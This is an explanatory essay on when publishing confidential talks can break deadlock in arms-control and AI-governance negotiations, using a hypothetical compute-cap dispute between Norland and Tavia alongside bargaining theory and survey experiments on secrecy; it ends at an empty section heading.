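# Making confidential negotiations public to break deadlock in arms-control and AI talks

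## Confidential talks and the ways they become public

Governments negotiate most limits on weapons in private, and since 2023 governments and companies have discussed limits on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in much the same way. Negotiators tell the public little until they have an agreement to sign. Talks often reach deadlock before then, meaning that neither side will make the next concession, whether the talks continue or lapse. One side may then disclose that the talks exist, what the parties proposed, or why the talks failed. It hopes that voters, legislators or allies will press the other side to compromise.

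Politicians and scholars have argued about openness in diplomacy for a century. After the First World War, US president Woodrow Wilson and others called for a "new diplomacy" conducted in public. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of power politics, later replied that publicity turned negotiation into a propaganda contest. Diplomats publicly declared grand principles, he argued, and their governments could not retreat from them without risking their own survival. Wanis-St. John recounts the dispute in *Back Channel Negotiation* (2016), a review of the scholarship on secret talks.

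Suppose that two countries, Norland and Tavia, both have companies that train very large AI models. Their governments are negotiating a cap on compute, meaning the chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation these perform. Neither government trusts the other to keep to a cap, so they also need verification, a way for each side to check on the other.

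### Channels and tracks

Norland's and Tavia's diplomats meet every two months in Geneva. Both governments acknowledge the meetings, and after each one they publish readouts, their own summaries of what took place. These meetings are a front channel, even if the readouts contain nothing of substance. In a back channel, the governments hide the meetings themselves. Wanis-St. John defines a back channel as official negotiation, conducted in secret, that complements or replaces the acknowledged kind. For example, Norland's president might secretly send an adviser to a hotel in a third country to speak for the president in a meeting with the Tavian leader's chief of staff.

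Diplomats also sort talks by who takes part. *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained*, by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, distinguishes three tracks. Front-channel and back-channel talks both belong to Track I, because officials conduct them in their official capacity.

| Talks | Who attends | What they can commit to |
|---|---|---|
| Front channel (Track I) | Ministers, diplomats and other officials | An agreement that binds the government, once those whose consent it needs at home have given it |
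| Back channel (Track I) | A few officials or envoys with a leader's authority | Conditional offers, which the leader can still deny |
| Track 1.5 | Officials acting privately, together with outside experts | Nothing; officials can test an idea and take the reaction home |
| Track II | Outside experts only | Nothing; the experts can draft proposals and recommend them |

The lower rows overlap. Fraser (2012), in *Track Two Diplomacy*, notes that Track 1.5 can also include people who hold no office but have something close to instructions from their governments. *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* likewise describes participants ranging from complete outsiders to people very close to power. So when a retired Tavian general says at a conference that Tavia could accept foreign inspectors, the Norlanders present cannot be sure whether this is a personal opinion or a message from the Tavian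 government.

Such a remark can have an effect only if someone passes it on to officials. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) calls this "transfer" and says it usually happens through confidential briefings and memos to officials, and through speeches and newspaper articles for everyone else. Some meetings also produce joint statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) collects several from meetings that included Chinese and American participants. One, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2023, called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, though they were not required to comply. Track II talks can still cover the details that officials would need. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) recommends that such dialogues discuss compute thresholds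 and systems for registering models.

USIP observes that people often call Track 1.5 and Track II talks "back channel" diplomacy. This blurs a distinction that matters once talks become public, because a leak from a back channel reveals what a government was willing to offer, while a leak from Track II reveals the views of some professors and retired officials.

### Why negotiators promise silence, and how

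Most serious offers are conditional, but the public seldom hears them that way. Suppose Norland's delegate says that Norland could accept a higher cap if Tavia let its inspectors in. If the offer stays private and Tavia refuses the inspectors, Norland loses little. If a newspaper reports it, the public hears that Norland will accept a higher cap, and Tavia can open the next round from there. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, two scholars of crisis bargaining whose work Wanis-St. John summarises, argued that a government can retreat more easily from a private concession than from a public one. They also noted that a government bargaining in secret cannot use a public commitment as leverage, and that its threats carry less weight.

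Secrecy also protects negotiators from people who want the talks to fail. *The Pros and Cons of Back-Channel Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, adds that secrecy lets governments get around their own preconditions. If Tavia's leader has vowed not to negotiate until Norland lifts its ban on chip exports, a back channel lets talks start while the vow stands. Even the existence of talks can be sensitive. An article from the US Naval Postgraduate School on unofficial nuclear dialogue with China notes that merely acknowledging a need for talks can have political implications.

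Promises of confidentiality vary widely in strength. Delegations may agree not to talk to the press, or to publish only a joint readout. *Secret Negotiations*, also from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes "no leaks" pacts that rest on a handshake when the parties trust each other, and binding non-disclosure agreements, which companies often sign before they exchange confidential information. If a government breaks a handshake agreement with another, the other has no court to go to, but it can stop making offers.

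Unofficial meetings often use the Chatham House Rule, named after the London institute where it originated. The Rule lets participants use the information they receive but not reveal the identity or affiliation of the speaker or any other participant. They can therefore make public what was said, although people sometimes mistake the Rule for a promise of secrecy. A Norlander who writes that "someone at a recent meeting suggested Tavia might accept inspectors" has kept the Rule but may still have caused trouble for the general. Organisers who want more protection can hold the meeting off the record.

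Classification is a matter of law. *The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen 2013), a study of how the US government treats leaks, explains that US officials may classify information about foreign relations and information that comes from foreign governments. An employee who deliberately leaks classified information usually breaks at least one criminal statute. Yet Pozen counted only about a dozen prosecutions for leaks to the media in the 96 years after Congress passed the Espionage Act in 1917. Norland's classification rules also bind only Norlanders. Tavia has its own rules, and its government can change what they cover.

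### Five causes of deadlock

The simplest cause of deadlock is that there is no deal both sides would accept. Norland would rather have no agreement than a cap above 100,000 chips for any one training run, and Tavia would rather have none than a cap below 200,000. The zone of agreement, the set of deals every party prefers to no deal, is empty. Publishing the offers does not add any deals to it, but publicity could make the lack of a deal more painful. If Tavian voters learn that their government turned down a cap, and blame the government for the next accident with an AI system, it may decide that a cap of 100,000 chips is better than no deal. According to Wanis-St. John, negotiation analysts consider worsening the other side's alternative to agreement an ordinary bargaining move.

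In other cases, there is a deal both sides would accept, but they cannot find it. Tavia would accept 90,000 chips but keeps asking for 200,000, because a party that reveals its limit can expect to be held to it. Disclosure helps little here, because Norland knows what Tavia's delegates demanded but not what they would settle for. Private conversation seems a better remedy, and Howard Raiffa, one of the founders of negotiation analysis, recommended informal dialogue before formal bargaining to reduce this kind of uncertainty.

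The two delegations may also agree with each other and still be stuck because a ratifier would refuse the deal. A ratifier is anyone whose consent a deal needs at home, such as a legislature, an army, a ruling party or a company's board. Tavia's army, for example, might want very large models of its own and reject any cap. The political scientist Robert Putnam described leaders as playing at two tables, one with foreigners and one with their own side, and suggested that groups in the two countries might form alliances with each other. Norland's disclosure could be a bid for such an alliance with the Tavian scientists and companies who would like a cap. Publicity can probably help more with this cause of deadlock than with the other four, provided that the ratifier cares what the public thinks. A legislature close to an election might care, but publicity may only alert an army to a deal it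 wants to stop.

Fear of conceding first is harder to overcome in public. The psychologists Jeffrey Rubin and Bert Brown, whose survey of bargaining experiments Wanis-St. John draws on, observed that negotiators can't reach agreement without concessions, yet everyone, including the one who concedes, tends to see a concession as weakness. Norland and Tavia would both accept 150,000 chips, but each waits for the other to propose that number. Publicity tends to prolong the wait because it creates audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a public position. A joint announcement is the exception, because neither government concedes first if both publish their concessions at the same time.

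Lastly, the parties may agree on a cap but not on how to verify it. Norland insists on inspectors inside Tavian data centres, and Tavia believes that the inspectors would copy its chip designs. Public pressure does not produce an inspection method, though it might draw in engineers who can. Such problems tend to be solved by design. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives an example from aerial observation, where the observed country can supply the aircraft. This removes at least the worry that the visitors have hidden something on board.

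All five look much the same to Norland, because Tavia's delegates say no each time and have every reason to be vague about why. If Norland thinks the delegates are being stubborn when the real obstacle is the army, it may publish Tavia's most generous offer to shame them, which would give the army its evidence.

### Kinds of disclosure

Whom a disclosure hurts depends largely on what it reveals. Norland might reveal only that the talks exist, which matters most when they run through a back channel. That news may be meant for an audience abroad. *The sound of silence*, an article on US negotiations over military bases, argues that leaders who publicise or hide talks are often thinking of third countries. If Norland publishes its own offer, it gives away only its own secret, but it will find the offer awkward to withdraw. Publishing Tavia's offer is much more serious, because it exposes the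 Tavians who made it to their own ratifiers. Publishing the full text of a draft gives outsiders the context that a single quoted clause lacks, but it exposes both sides. If Norland instead announces why the talks failed, it offers an interpretation that outsiders can rarely check without the documents.

It also matters who makes the disclosure. A joint disclosure breaks no promise. A unilateral one comes openly from one government, which has to answer for it. A leak is a disclosure that the leaker's own government or organisation has not openly authorised, though it may have approved it privately. Pozen separates true leaks from "plants", which the president or the president's aides have approved, and coins the word "pleaks" for the large grey area in between, such as when a senior official has general permission to talk to a reporter but no clearance for the particular remark. He argues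 that this ambiguity helps the White House, because readers cannot tell which anonymous stories it arranged. It is a hazard for foreign negotiators. When Tavia's offer appears in a Norland newspaper, the Tavians do not know whether Norland's government betrayed them or failed to control its own officials. Third parties can also disclose talks, such as an ally whom Norland briefed, a hacker, or a journalist who recognised the adviser at the hotel.

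A disclosure can come during live talks, at deadlock or after a deal. Wanis-St. John reports that Dean Pruitt, Jeffrey Rubin and Sung Hee Kim advised mediators to begin behind closed doors and open up gradually once agreement is near or complete. An audience makes negotiators rigid, at first about their demands and later about the agreement, which is what the mediator wants. Disclosure at deadlock does not fit this advice, because there is no agreement for the public to hold anyone to, and the offers already made are still worth protecting if the talks might resume.

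Leaks with the same content, source and timing can have opposite aims. *The Causes and Effects of Leaks in International Negotiations* (Castle and Pelc, 2019), a study of trade talks, distinguishes offensive leaks, meant to spur the parties to more ambitious commitments, from defensive ones, meant to reduce commitments. A Tavian officer who passes the inspection clause to a newspaper in order to sink the cap is leaking defensively. NFTC, a business lobby that favours trade deals, complained of this tactic in *The Art of the Leak*. It said that opponents in trade negotiations publish a government's position and exaggerate its importance, knowing that the government cannot answer fully without breaching its own confidentiality rules. NFTC conceded that the tactic had yet to succeed, although it did slow the negotiators down.

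Assigning blame is a separate aim. A government that has given up on a deal may still want its voters or allies to know whose fault the failure was. Its announcement can look much like one meant to restart the talks, and the best way to tell them apart is to check whether the other side still has anything to accept. Norland might announce that it offered 150,000 chips with inspections, that Tavia has not agreed, and that the offer stands until March. Tavia's leader can then accept the offer or propose extending the deadline to April. If Norland instead announces that Tavia never negotiated in good faith, Tavia can only deny it.

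## What bargaining theory predicts about secrecy and publicity

Two governments can want the same agreement and still fail to reach it, because each also wants the best terms for itself. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, traces this idea to the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1960 Schelling also explained why a negotiator might want an audience. Suppose two countries, Norland and Tavia, are negotiating. If Norland's president is free to settle for less, Tavia has a reason to hold out. But if the president has promised voters a certain minimum, and would lose office for accepting less, Tavia must agree to that minimum or get no deal. The president gains bargaining power by giving up the freedom to compromise. Tavia has to hear of the promise and believe it, so the president makes it in public.

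### Competing pledges

Suppose that A and B have 100 units to divide, such as the total number of chips a treaty would allow them. A would rather have no deal than get fewer than 40 units, and B would rather have no deal than get fewer than 45. A's share can therefore be anywhere from 40 to 55. If they split the difference, A gets 47.5.

Now A's president pledges on television to bring home at least 50. A's share in any deal must now fall between 50 and 55, and splitting the difference gives A 52.5, five units more than before, though A has offered nothing in return. B's leader then pledges to bring home at least 55. The two pledges add up to 105, so no deal can satisfy both, although any division available before the speeches would still leave both countries better off than no deal.

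If B were certain that A's president would keep the pledge, B would do better to accept 47.5 than to get no deal. But B's leader may speak before hearing about A's pledge, or may think that A is bluffing. Schelling warned that a negotiator could take an immovable position that the other side could not meet.

In 2005, the political scientists Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar built a formal model of competing pledges. Each negotiator first decides how much to demand in public, and is later penalised at home for settling for less. When the two face similar penalties, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by making a high public demand, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had made one. Their *Public commitment in crisis bargaining* (2009) extends the argument to crises that can end in war. Here each side already knows what the other would accept, so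 both use pledges purely for leverage. These pledges can still cause war, even though many theories of war depend on one side misjudging the other. Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that governments have good reason to negotiate in secret.

The damage the pledges do depends on how much leaders lose by breaking them. Suppose that each leader who breaks a pledge loses the equivalent of 4 units, and that walking away from the talks breaks no promise. A's president, who pledged 50, will accept 44, which is the original minimum of 40 plus 4 to make up for the embarrassment. B's leader will accept 49. Those minimums add up to 93, so a deal is still possible, though at least one leader must break a pledge to get it. If the loss is 8 units, the minimums rise to 48 and 53, which add up to 101, and no deal is possible. The threshold is 7.5 units each, half the width of the original zone of agreement, so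 the narrower that zone is, the smaller the loss needed to eliminate it.

### Audience costs and private threats

James Fearon, another political scientist, named these costs "audience costs" in 1994 and argued that they can also help show whether a government is serious. In Fearon's model, two governments dispute something that both want, and neither knows whether the other would rather fight than give way. Each would claim in private to be willing to fight, so private claims prove little. At every moment each government can escalate, back down or attack, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation goes on. This gives a bluffing leader a reason to back down early, so the other side can infer that a leader who stays in is more likely to be serious. Fearon predicted that governments with strong domestic audiences, especially democracies, would signal their intentions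 more clearly and back down less often.

By the same logic, Tavia has more reason to believe Norland's threat to leave the talks if Norland's president makes it in a public speech. The speech also makes it harder for Norland to stay if Tavia refuses to give in.

Fearon's argument concerns the leader who makes a threat. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki, 2007) also considers the domestic audience of the leader who receives it. If Norland threatens Tavia publicly, Tavia's leader can't give way without humiliation. If the threat is private, Tavia has less reason to believe it, but its leader can give way without anyone at home noticing. Kurizaki proved that these effects can offset each other, so a private threat of limited credibility can work as well as a fully credible public one. He illustrates this with the dispute between the United States and Britain over Alaska's border with Canada.

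Private threats may also be more believable than Fearon's model implies. Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) points out that a threat over one issue can damage the whole relationship between two countries. A government that doesn't care much about the issue will not want to run that risk, so even a private threat is some evidence that the government cares. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011) also cites the political scientist Anne Sartori's argument that governments need a reputation for honesty in later bargaining and would lose it if they were caught bluffing. A negotiator therefore does not always need publicity to make a threat believable, and publicity makes it harder for the other side to give in.

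Some scholars doubt that audience costs matter much. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders mostly avoid threats clear enough to trap them, and that voters care more about whether a policy is good than whether it matches an earlier speech. According to Carson (2011), in *Blame Dynamics and Audience Cost Theory*, voters punish a leader only if they both dislike the broken commitment and hold the leader responsible for it. A president who can plausibly say that circumstances changed may therefore escape blame. *The Power of Compromise* (2020) also challenges the assumption that leaders lose their constituents' respect by compromising, and tests how they might avoid a political penalty for it.

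Voters may have reason to punish a leader for backing down even when doing so spares the country a bad war. In *Optimal Domestic Constraints in International Crises*, Ashworth and Ramsay (2019) work out which rule for keeping or removing leaders would serve citizens best. Under that rule, citizens always punish a leader who starts a crisis and then backs down, presumably because this discourages leaders from starting crises they don't mean to see through. Whether citizens should also punish a leader for backing down rather than going to war depends on the status quo and on how costly the war would be.

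Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, reply with evidence from a randomised experiment, which supports the idea that audience costs exist and that presidents can control their size before fighting begins. The objection is still partly right, because leaders who can control these costs can also avoid them. A vague public statement therefore probably creates little leverage and little danger of deadlock. An explicit numerical pledge can create more of both, and the arithmetic above shows that its audience cost need not be large to do so if the zone of agreement is narrow.

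### Negotiating in front of one's own side

Publicity can harden positions even if no leader makes a pledge. In the model in *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage 2004), citizens are unsure whether their representative shares their interests. If they can watch the talks, the representative can demonstrate loyalty by demanding more than is sensible, and may look disloyal for making a reasonable concession. If citizens see only the final agreement, the representative gains much less from posturing. Stasavage therefore expects open talks to break down more often.

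Negotiating in public helps citizens discover a representative who is working against them. Wanis-St. John notes that negotiators using back channels can agree to things their own people would not want. Unfortunately, the benefit of publicity is greatest in the same circumstances as the harm from publicity. If Norlanders already trusted their delegates, the delegates would have little to prove and could safely negotiate in public, but Norlanders would also learn less by watching.

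A negotiator's audience can be an employer rather than the voters. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, models negotiations in which employers are unsure how well their negotiators can judge what the opponent would accept. A skilled negotiator knows when it is safe to push hard. When the talks are open, an unskilled one pushes hard too, to look skilled. So a Norland delegate whose ministry reads full transcripts of the talks might turn down a fair offer to look shrewd, even if the public learns nothing.

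*Negotiating with your mouth full* argues that opening formal meetings to the public also gives negotiators an incentive to move sensitive matters to informal, more opaque settings. The article examines this using records from 1990 to 2019 of the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the member states negotiate, focusing on the ministers' use of informal breaks. If Norland publishes what delegates say in Geneva, they may start to read prepared statements there and bargain over lunch instead.

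### Ratifiers who would accept a deal

Putnam's two-level game gives the best theoretical case for disclosure. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam 1988) defines a government's win-set as all the agreements its ratifiers would accept, whether by formal vote or informally. Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap. A larger win-set makes agreement more likely, but it also weakens the negotiator, who can no longer say that the legislature would reject the other side's terms. Negotiators therefore have a reason to exaggerate how hard their ratifiers are to satisfy.

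Putnam's main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy by an amount equal to 1 per cent of its national product, the United States promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 per cent growth. The governments carried out nearly all of this. Putnam found that a powerful minority inside each government already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding but was outnumbered, and that foreign pressure tipped the balance. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. In Japan, an official from the ministry of finance, which opposed the stimulus, attributed the result to "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while an official from the trade ministry guessed half and half.

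A government might hope to create this kind of alliance by disclosing an offer, but the German case shows how delicate such an alliance can be. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus but publicly pretended to be reluctant until the end. Publishing the demand on Germany would not have harmed him, but publishing his private views would have shown opponents of the stimulus that he was not really under duress.

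Leaders don't always behave as the two-level game suggests. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (Milne, 2011) uses archival research on the Vietnam talks to challenge the theory. Still, a small change to the 100-unit example shows how disclosure could work through ratifiers.

This time nobody has made a pledge, and the talks are stuck because B demands 65. B's leader would personally accept 45 but believes the legislature would refuse anything below 65. A needs at least 40, so it can give B at most 60, and no agreement is possible while B's leader holds that belief. A has privately offered B 55. A now publishes the offer, newspapers in B debate it, and it becomes clear that the legislature would accept as little as 50. Both sides can then accept any share for B between 50 and 60, including the 55 that A offered.

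Publication works here because the only obstacle was a mistaken belief about what the ratifiers would accept, and publication corrects it. If the legislature really did insist on 65, A would have revealed its offer without breaking the deadlock. B's legislators might also read about the offer and decide that A could be pushed to 60. A's own legislature would learn that its government was willing to settle for 45. If it responded by insisting on 50, an even split would be the only deal left, and A would have to withdraw the offer it had just published. B's leader could have avoided all these risks by sounding out a few senior legislators in confidence.

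B's leader might instead have demanded 65 as a tactic, knowing that the legislature would accept 50. Publication would then expose the bluff and strengthen A's case, but B's leader would have to retreat in public, which Kurizaki's model suggests is harder than retreating in private.

### Offers designed to fail

A negotiator may also publish an offer without wanting the other side to accept it. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) models bargaining between the US Congress and the president. In the model, Congress knows exactly which bills the president would sign, but voters don't know whether the president is a moderate or an extremist. The president wants to look moderate, while Congress wants the president to look extreme. Congress therefore sometimes sends a bill it knows the president will veto, when it could have sent a compromise that both preferred to existing law.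 The two would reach a deal if voters were not watching.

Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, give the conditions. Policies lie along a line. Existing policy is at *q*, an extreme president's favourite policy is at *e*, and a moderate president's favourite is further along at *m*. Voters think the president is extreme with probability *π*. A number *K* measures how much more the president cares about policy, as against reputation, than Congress does. If the president really is extreme, Congress prefers to provoke a veto when

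*K* × (1 − *π*) × (*m* − *e*) > 2(*e* − *q*).

The left side measures what Congress gains by revealing the president as an extremist, and the right side measures what it would gain in policy from a compromise. Take *q* = 0, *e* = 1, *m* = 5 and *K* = 1.25. If voters think the chance that the president is extreme is one in four, the left side is 3.75 and the right side is 2, so Congress provokes the veto. If voters already think the chance is three in four, the left side falls to 1.25 and Congress compromises. A second condition puts an upper limit on *K*, because if Congress cared too little about policy compared with the president, voters could learn nothing from its bills.

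Cameron and McCarty derive several predictions from this, including that Congress should provoke vetoes more often in election years and more often when the public thinks the president's views are close to its own. Using data from 1956 to 1992, Groseclose and McCarty tested a different prediction, that a veto should hurt the president. They found that a veto of a major bill lowered the president's approval by about two percentage points.

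They suggest that the same logic applies to leaders in international negotiations, who also have to please voters and politicians, although they tested it only on American vetoes. Norland could offer a cap with inspection terms that it knows Tavia must refuse, wait for the refusal, and publish both. The offer would look generous to anyone who didn't know what Tavia could accept. The tactic depends on that ignorance, so a full record of the talks would weaken it, particularly if the record showed that Norland had passed over a milder proposal. It is probably a bad sign if a government publishes only its last offer.

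### Inspections that endanger the side inspected

In arms talks, unlike budget talks, letting the other side check compliance can expose a state to attack. For example, a visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons can also reveal how best to attack the base. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman argue that a state could remove this fear by allowing inspections.

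In their model, one state might arm and the other might monitor it. Let Tavia be the state that might arm. Norland rewards Tavia for staying within the agreed limit and withdraws the reward if it detects cheating. If Tavia admits no inspectors, Norland has to rely on spies and satellites. Leaving out the discount that both sides apply to future gains, a deal without inspectors can hold only if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)] × *S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

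Here *p* is the chance that a secret effort to arm succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that Norland detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the value the deal creates, which is the most Norland can offer as a reward. *G* is what Tavia gains by becoming armed, compared with being caught and punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. If *p* is 10 per cent, *d* is 20 per cent, *S* is 20, *G* is 70 and *k* is 1, the left side is 5.6 and the right side is 6, so Tavia would cheat. If inspectors raised *d* to 50 per cent and nothing else changed, the left side would be 11 and Tavia would not cheat.

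But what inspectors learn can also improve Norland's prospects in a war or an arms race and worsen Tavia's. Norland might then do better by exploiting the information than by keeping the agreement. For a deal to work, inspections must reveal enough to deter Tavia from cheating but not so much that Norland abandons the deal, and sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

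Coe and Vaynman find it in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. They argue that it did so because it believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure that Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of those years limited the construction of large warships, which each side could count through espionage. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside the other's territory.

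The severity of the trade-off depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that arms control for technologies with both civilian and military uses is hardest when inspectors cannot easily tell the two uses apart and the technology is widely used in both the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors then have to look closely, which reveals a great deal. A data centre that trains a company's chatbot one month and an army's targeting system the next would fit this description.

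Publicity can easily make this kind of deadlock worse. A state that refuses inspectors because it is weak can hardly explain this publicly, so it looks as if it has something to hide. If public pressure forced it to let them in, it would still face the danger it feared. Coe and Vaynman also mention work by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson on a related problem that arises once a deal is in force. A state that publishes evidence of another's cheating may reveal how it collects intelligence and so lose the ability to catch the next violation. Publishing the evidence may also weaken other states' reasons to comply.

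### The conditions for disclosure

In theory, disclosure helps when the two sides would reach a deal if the other side's ratifiers knew what was on offer, or if their leader knew what those ratifiers would accept. The ratifiers must also care about public opinion or include a faction that already wants the deal. These conditions hold when A publishes its offer of 55. It also helps if the disclosing government leaves its offer open and makes no new pledge. A remains free to go to 57 if it says "We have offered 55 and the offer stands", but not if it says "We will never go above 55".

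Bargaining theory gives reasons against disclosure if the zone of agreement is narrow and both leaders are likely to respond with pledges, or if either leader needs to make a concession quietly. The same is true if the public suspects its own negotiators of disloyalty, since they will then have to posture. And if the dispute is about inspections that really would endanger the side inspected, public pressure doesn't address that danger.

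Timing also matters, though the formal models address it less. An event report from Tufts University on secret diplomacy describes how protected early talks can widen the zone of agreement by letting negotiators discuss taboo subjects. But secrecy leaves mediators to take the blame for a lack of progress, because they can't reveal who is obstructing the talks. If the secrecy lasts too long, domestic audiences may also feel blindsided and refuse to ratify the deal. This suggests briefing ratifiers before a deal is final, which a government can often do without publishing anything.

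### What the models cannot show

Fearon's reasoning favours public threats, and Kurizaki's often favours private ones. Each conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a model can't show how often its assumptions hold, so only evidence from real disputes and experiments can establish which effect is usually larger.

The example gives the minimum each side would accept, but real negotiators hide theirs. The damage from breaking a pledge is also hard to measure in the same units as a share of the deal. The models therefore predict the direction of an effect much more reliably than its size.

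Most of these models also treat a government as a single person with a single set of preferences. Putnam objected to this and suggested that scholars write "the state, they" instead of "the state, it". A leak often comes from one part of a government trying to defeat another, and a model with one decision-maker on each side can't represent such leaks.

A more serious gap, for a government considering publishing confidential talks, is that these models generally compare open talks with closed ones, or a public threat with a private one, and neither comparison includes a broken promise of confidentiality. If A had promised B confidentiality before publishing the 55, B would have learned something about A's promises as well as about its own legislature. What B learned about A's promises could easily hurt A more than what B learned about its legislature helped, especially if the two have to negotiate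 again over how to verify the deal.

Counting disclosures would not settle the matter either, because a threat to publish could work without being carried out. In the simplest model that Cameron and McCarty review, where everyone knows what everyone else wants, the president never vetoes anything, but Congress writes milder bills because he could. Similarly, if B's leader makes a concession because A might otherwise go to the newspapers, historians will find no disclosure to count.

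## What experiments and leak statistics show

A government that discloses confidential talks to break a deadlock needs people in the other country to notice, care, and blame their own leaders rather than the government that disclosed them. Those leaders then have to concede enough to produce a deal. Political scientists have tested the early steps with survey experiments. The later steps are harder to test because nobody can randomly assign real governments to secret or public talks. The best statistics on them come from American negotiations over military bases in the mid-twentieth century.

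### What the public thinks of secret talks

*Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) describes a survey experiment on American adults. The experiment first measured attitudes to secrecy in negotiations over security and economic agreements, then randomly varied the government's stated reason for it. Respondents were told that secrecy would make the talks more likely to succeed, that it would protect sensitive information, or that the government expected criticism from opponents at home or abroad. They generally disliked secrecy, but found it more acceptable if the talks involved sensitive information or if secrecy improved the chance of an agreement, and less acceptable if the government wanted to avoid criticism at home.

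A disclosure is therefore likely to start an argument about why the talks were secret. Suppose Norland reveals that it has been discussing a cap on compute with Tavia through a back channel. Tavians may well forgive the secrecy if their leader can say that the talks covered the layout of sensitive data centres, but they are less likely to if the leader seems to have been hiding from the legislature. Norland would also have to justify the secrecy, since it kept the talks secret until publishing suited it.

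In *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, Juhl and Hilpert (2019) measured how secrecy affects the popularity of the agreement itself. They wanted to explain the large European protests of 2015 and 2016 against the European Union's (EU's) trade deals with the United States and Canada. The protests grew even in countries with a trade surplus, such as Germany, and one common complaint was that the public could not follow the talks. In July 2017, they described an imaginary agreement between the EU and Australia to 2,575 members of a representative German survey panel.

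Half of the respondents read about a trade agreement that would probably benefit the German economy, although environmental organisations feared that it would increase air pollution. The other half read about an environmental agreement that also had one likely benefit and one drawback. Within each half, a third of the respondents learned nothing about how the parties had negotiated. Another third learned that the public had full access to information about each step and that all proposals went online immediately. The remaining third learned that the public had no such access and that the results went online only after the talks ended. Everyone then rated the agreement from 1 (very bad) to 6 (very good).

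The table gives the estimated chance that a respondent rated the agreement 4 or higher.

| What respondents learned about the talks | Trade agreement | Environmental agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The public could follow every step | 56% | 76% |
| Nothing | 44% | 76% |
| The public saw only the results | 36% | 57% |

Juhl and Hilpert found that secrecy lowers the likelihood of approval by almost 16 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. That figure understates the difference between open and secret talks, because it partly compares the secret version with the version that did not mention the process. Approval is about 20 points lower for secret talks than for fully open ones, for both kinds of agreement.

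Dislike of secrecy was widespread. People who said they personally gained from globalisation marked the secretly negotiated agreement down by 0.36 points on the six-point scale, and everyone else marked it down by 0.44. University graduates and skilled workers marked it down by 0.58, compared with 0.27 for people with fewer qualifications.

These effects are large for two sentences of text, but it isn't clear that they would help a government that discloses deadlocked talks. Respondents penalized the agreement, not whichever side was refusing to compromise. If Norland told Tavians that the talks were secret, it might make them less willing to accept any resulting deal. Respondents also judged a finished agreement, much as voters do when a treaty comes up for ratification. None of them learned of secret talks from one of the parties while the talks were still under way.

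Secrecy can matter when a legislature votes on an agreement. In 2012 the European Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, which governments had begun negotiating in 2006. It was the first trade agreement the Parliament had ever rejected. According to Juhl and Hilpert, the Parliament's main reasons were the secrecy of the negotiations and the possible threat to individual freedoms.

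People seem to care much less about secrecy once they know how a policy turned out. Myrick's *Why So Secretive?*, which predates her work on negotiations, examines covert action abroad, where one might expect Americans to object to secrecy most strongly. Opinion polls suggest that they do, although polls can't separate a dislike of secrecy from worries that covert action will fail or involve unsavoury methods. In a 2012 poll of 1,000 American adults on how far the United States should go to stop Iran from building a nuclear weapon, more supported military action than covert action.

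Myrick therefore ran three experiments that held the circumstances of an operation constant and varied whether the government had kept its role secret from the American public. Secrecy significantly reduced respondents' support when they did not know the outcome, but when they did, the outcome mattered far more than the secrecy. This was true even if the operation involved force, if the government had gone ahead despite widespread disapproval at home, or if secrecy had brought no operational advantage.

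People may treat secrecy as a clue to quality when they have little else to go on, which would reconcile these results with the German ones. Juhl and Hilpert's respondents had only one vague benefit and one vague drawback to weigh. During a deadlock the public has even less information, because there is no agreement to judge, so revealing that talks were secret may do the most damage then. A government would probably suffer less if it could also publish a draft with clear benefits.

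People can dislike secrecy and still be impressed by secret information. *The Secrecy Heuristic* (Travers, Van Boven and Judd, 2014) reports three experiments on American foreign policy. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates. A confidential offer that is later published may therefore seem more revealing than the same offer made at a press conference. This would help Norland if it wanted Tavians to believe that its offer was sincere, but it would equally help an opponent who published an alarming clause that Norland had already decided to drop.

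### Broken promises and settled opinions

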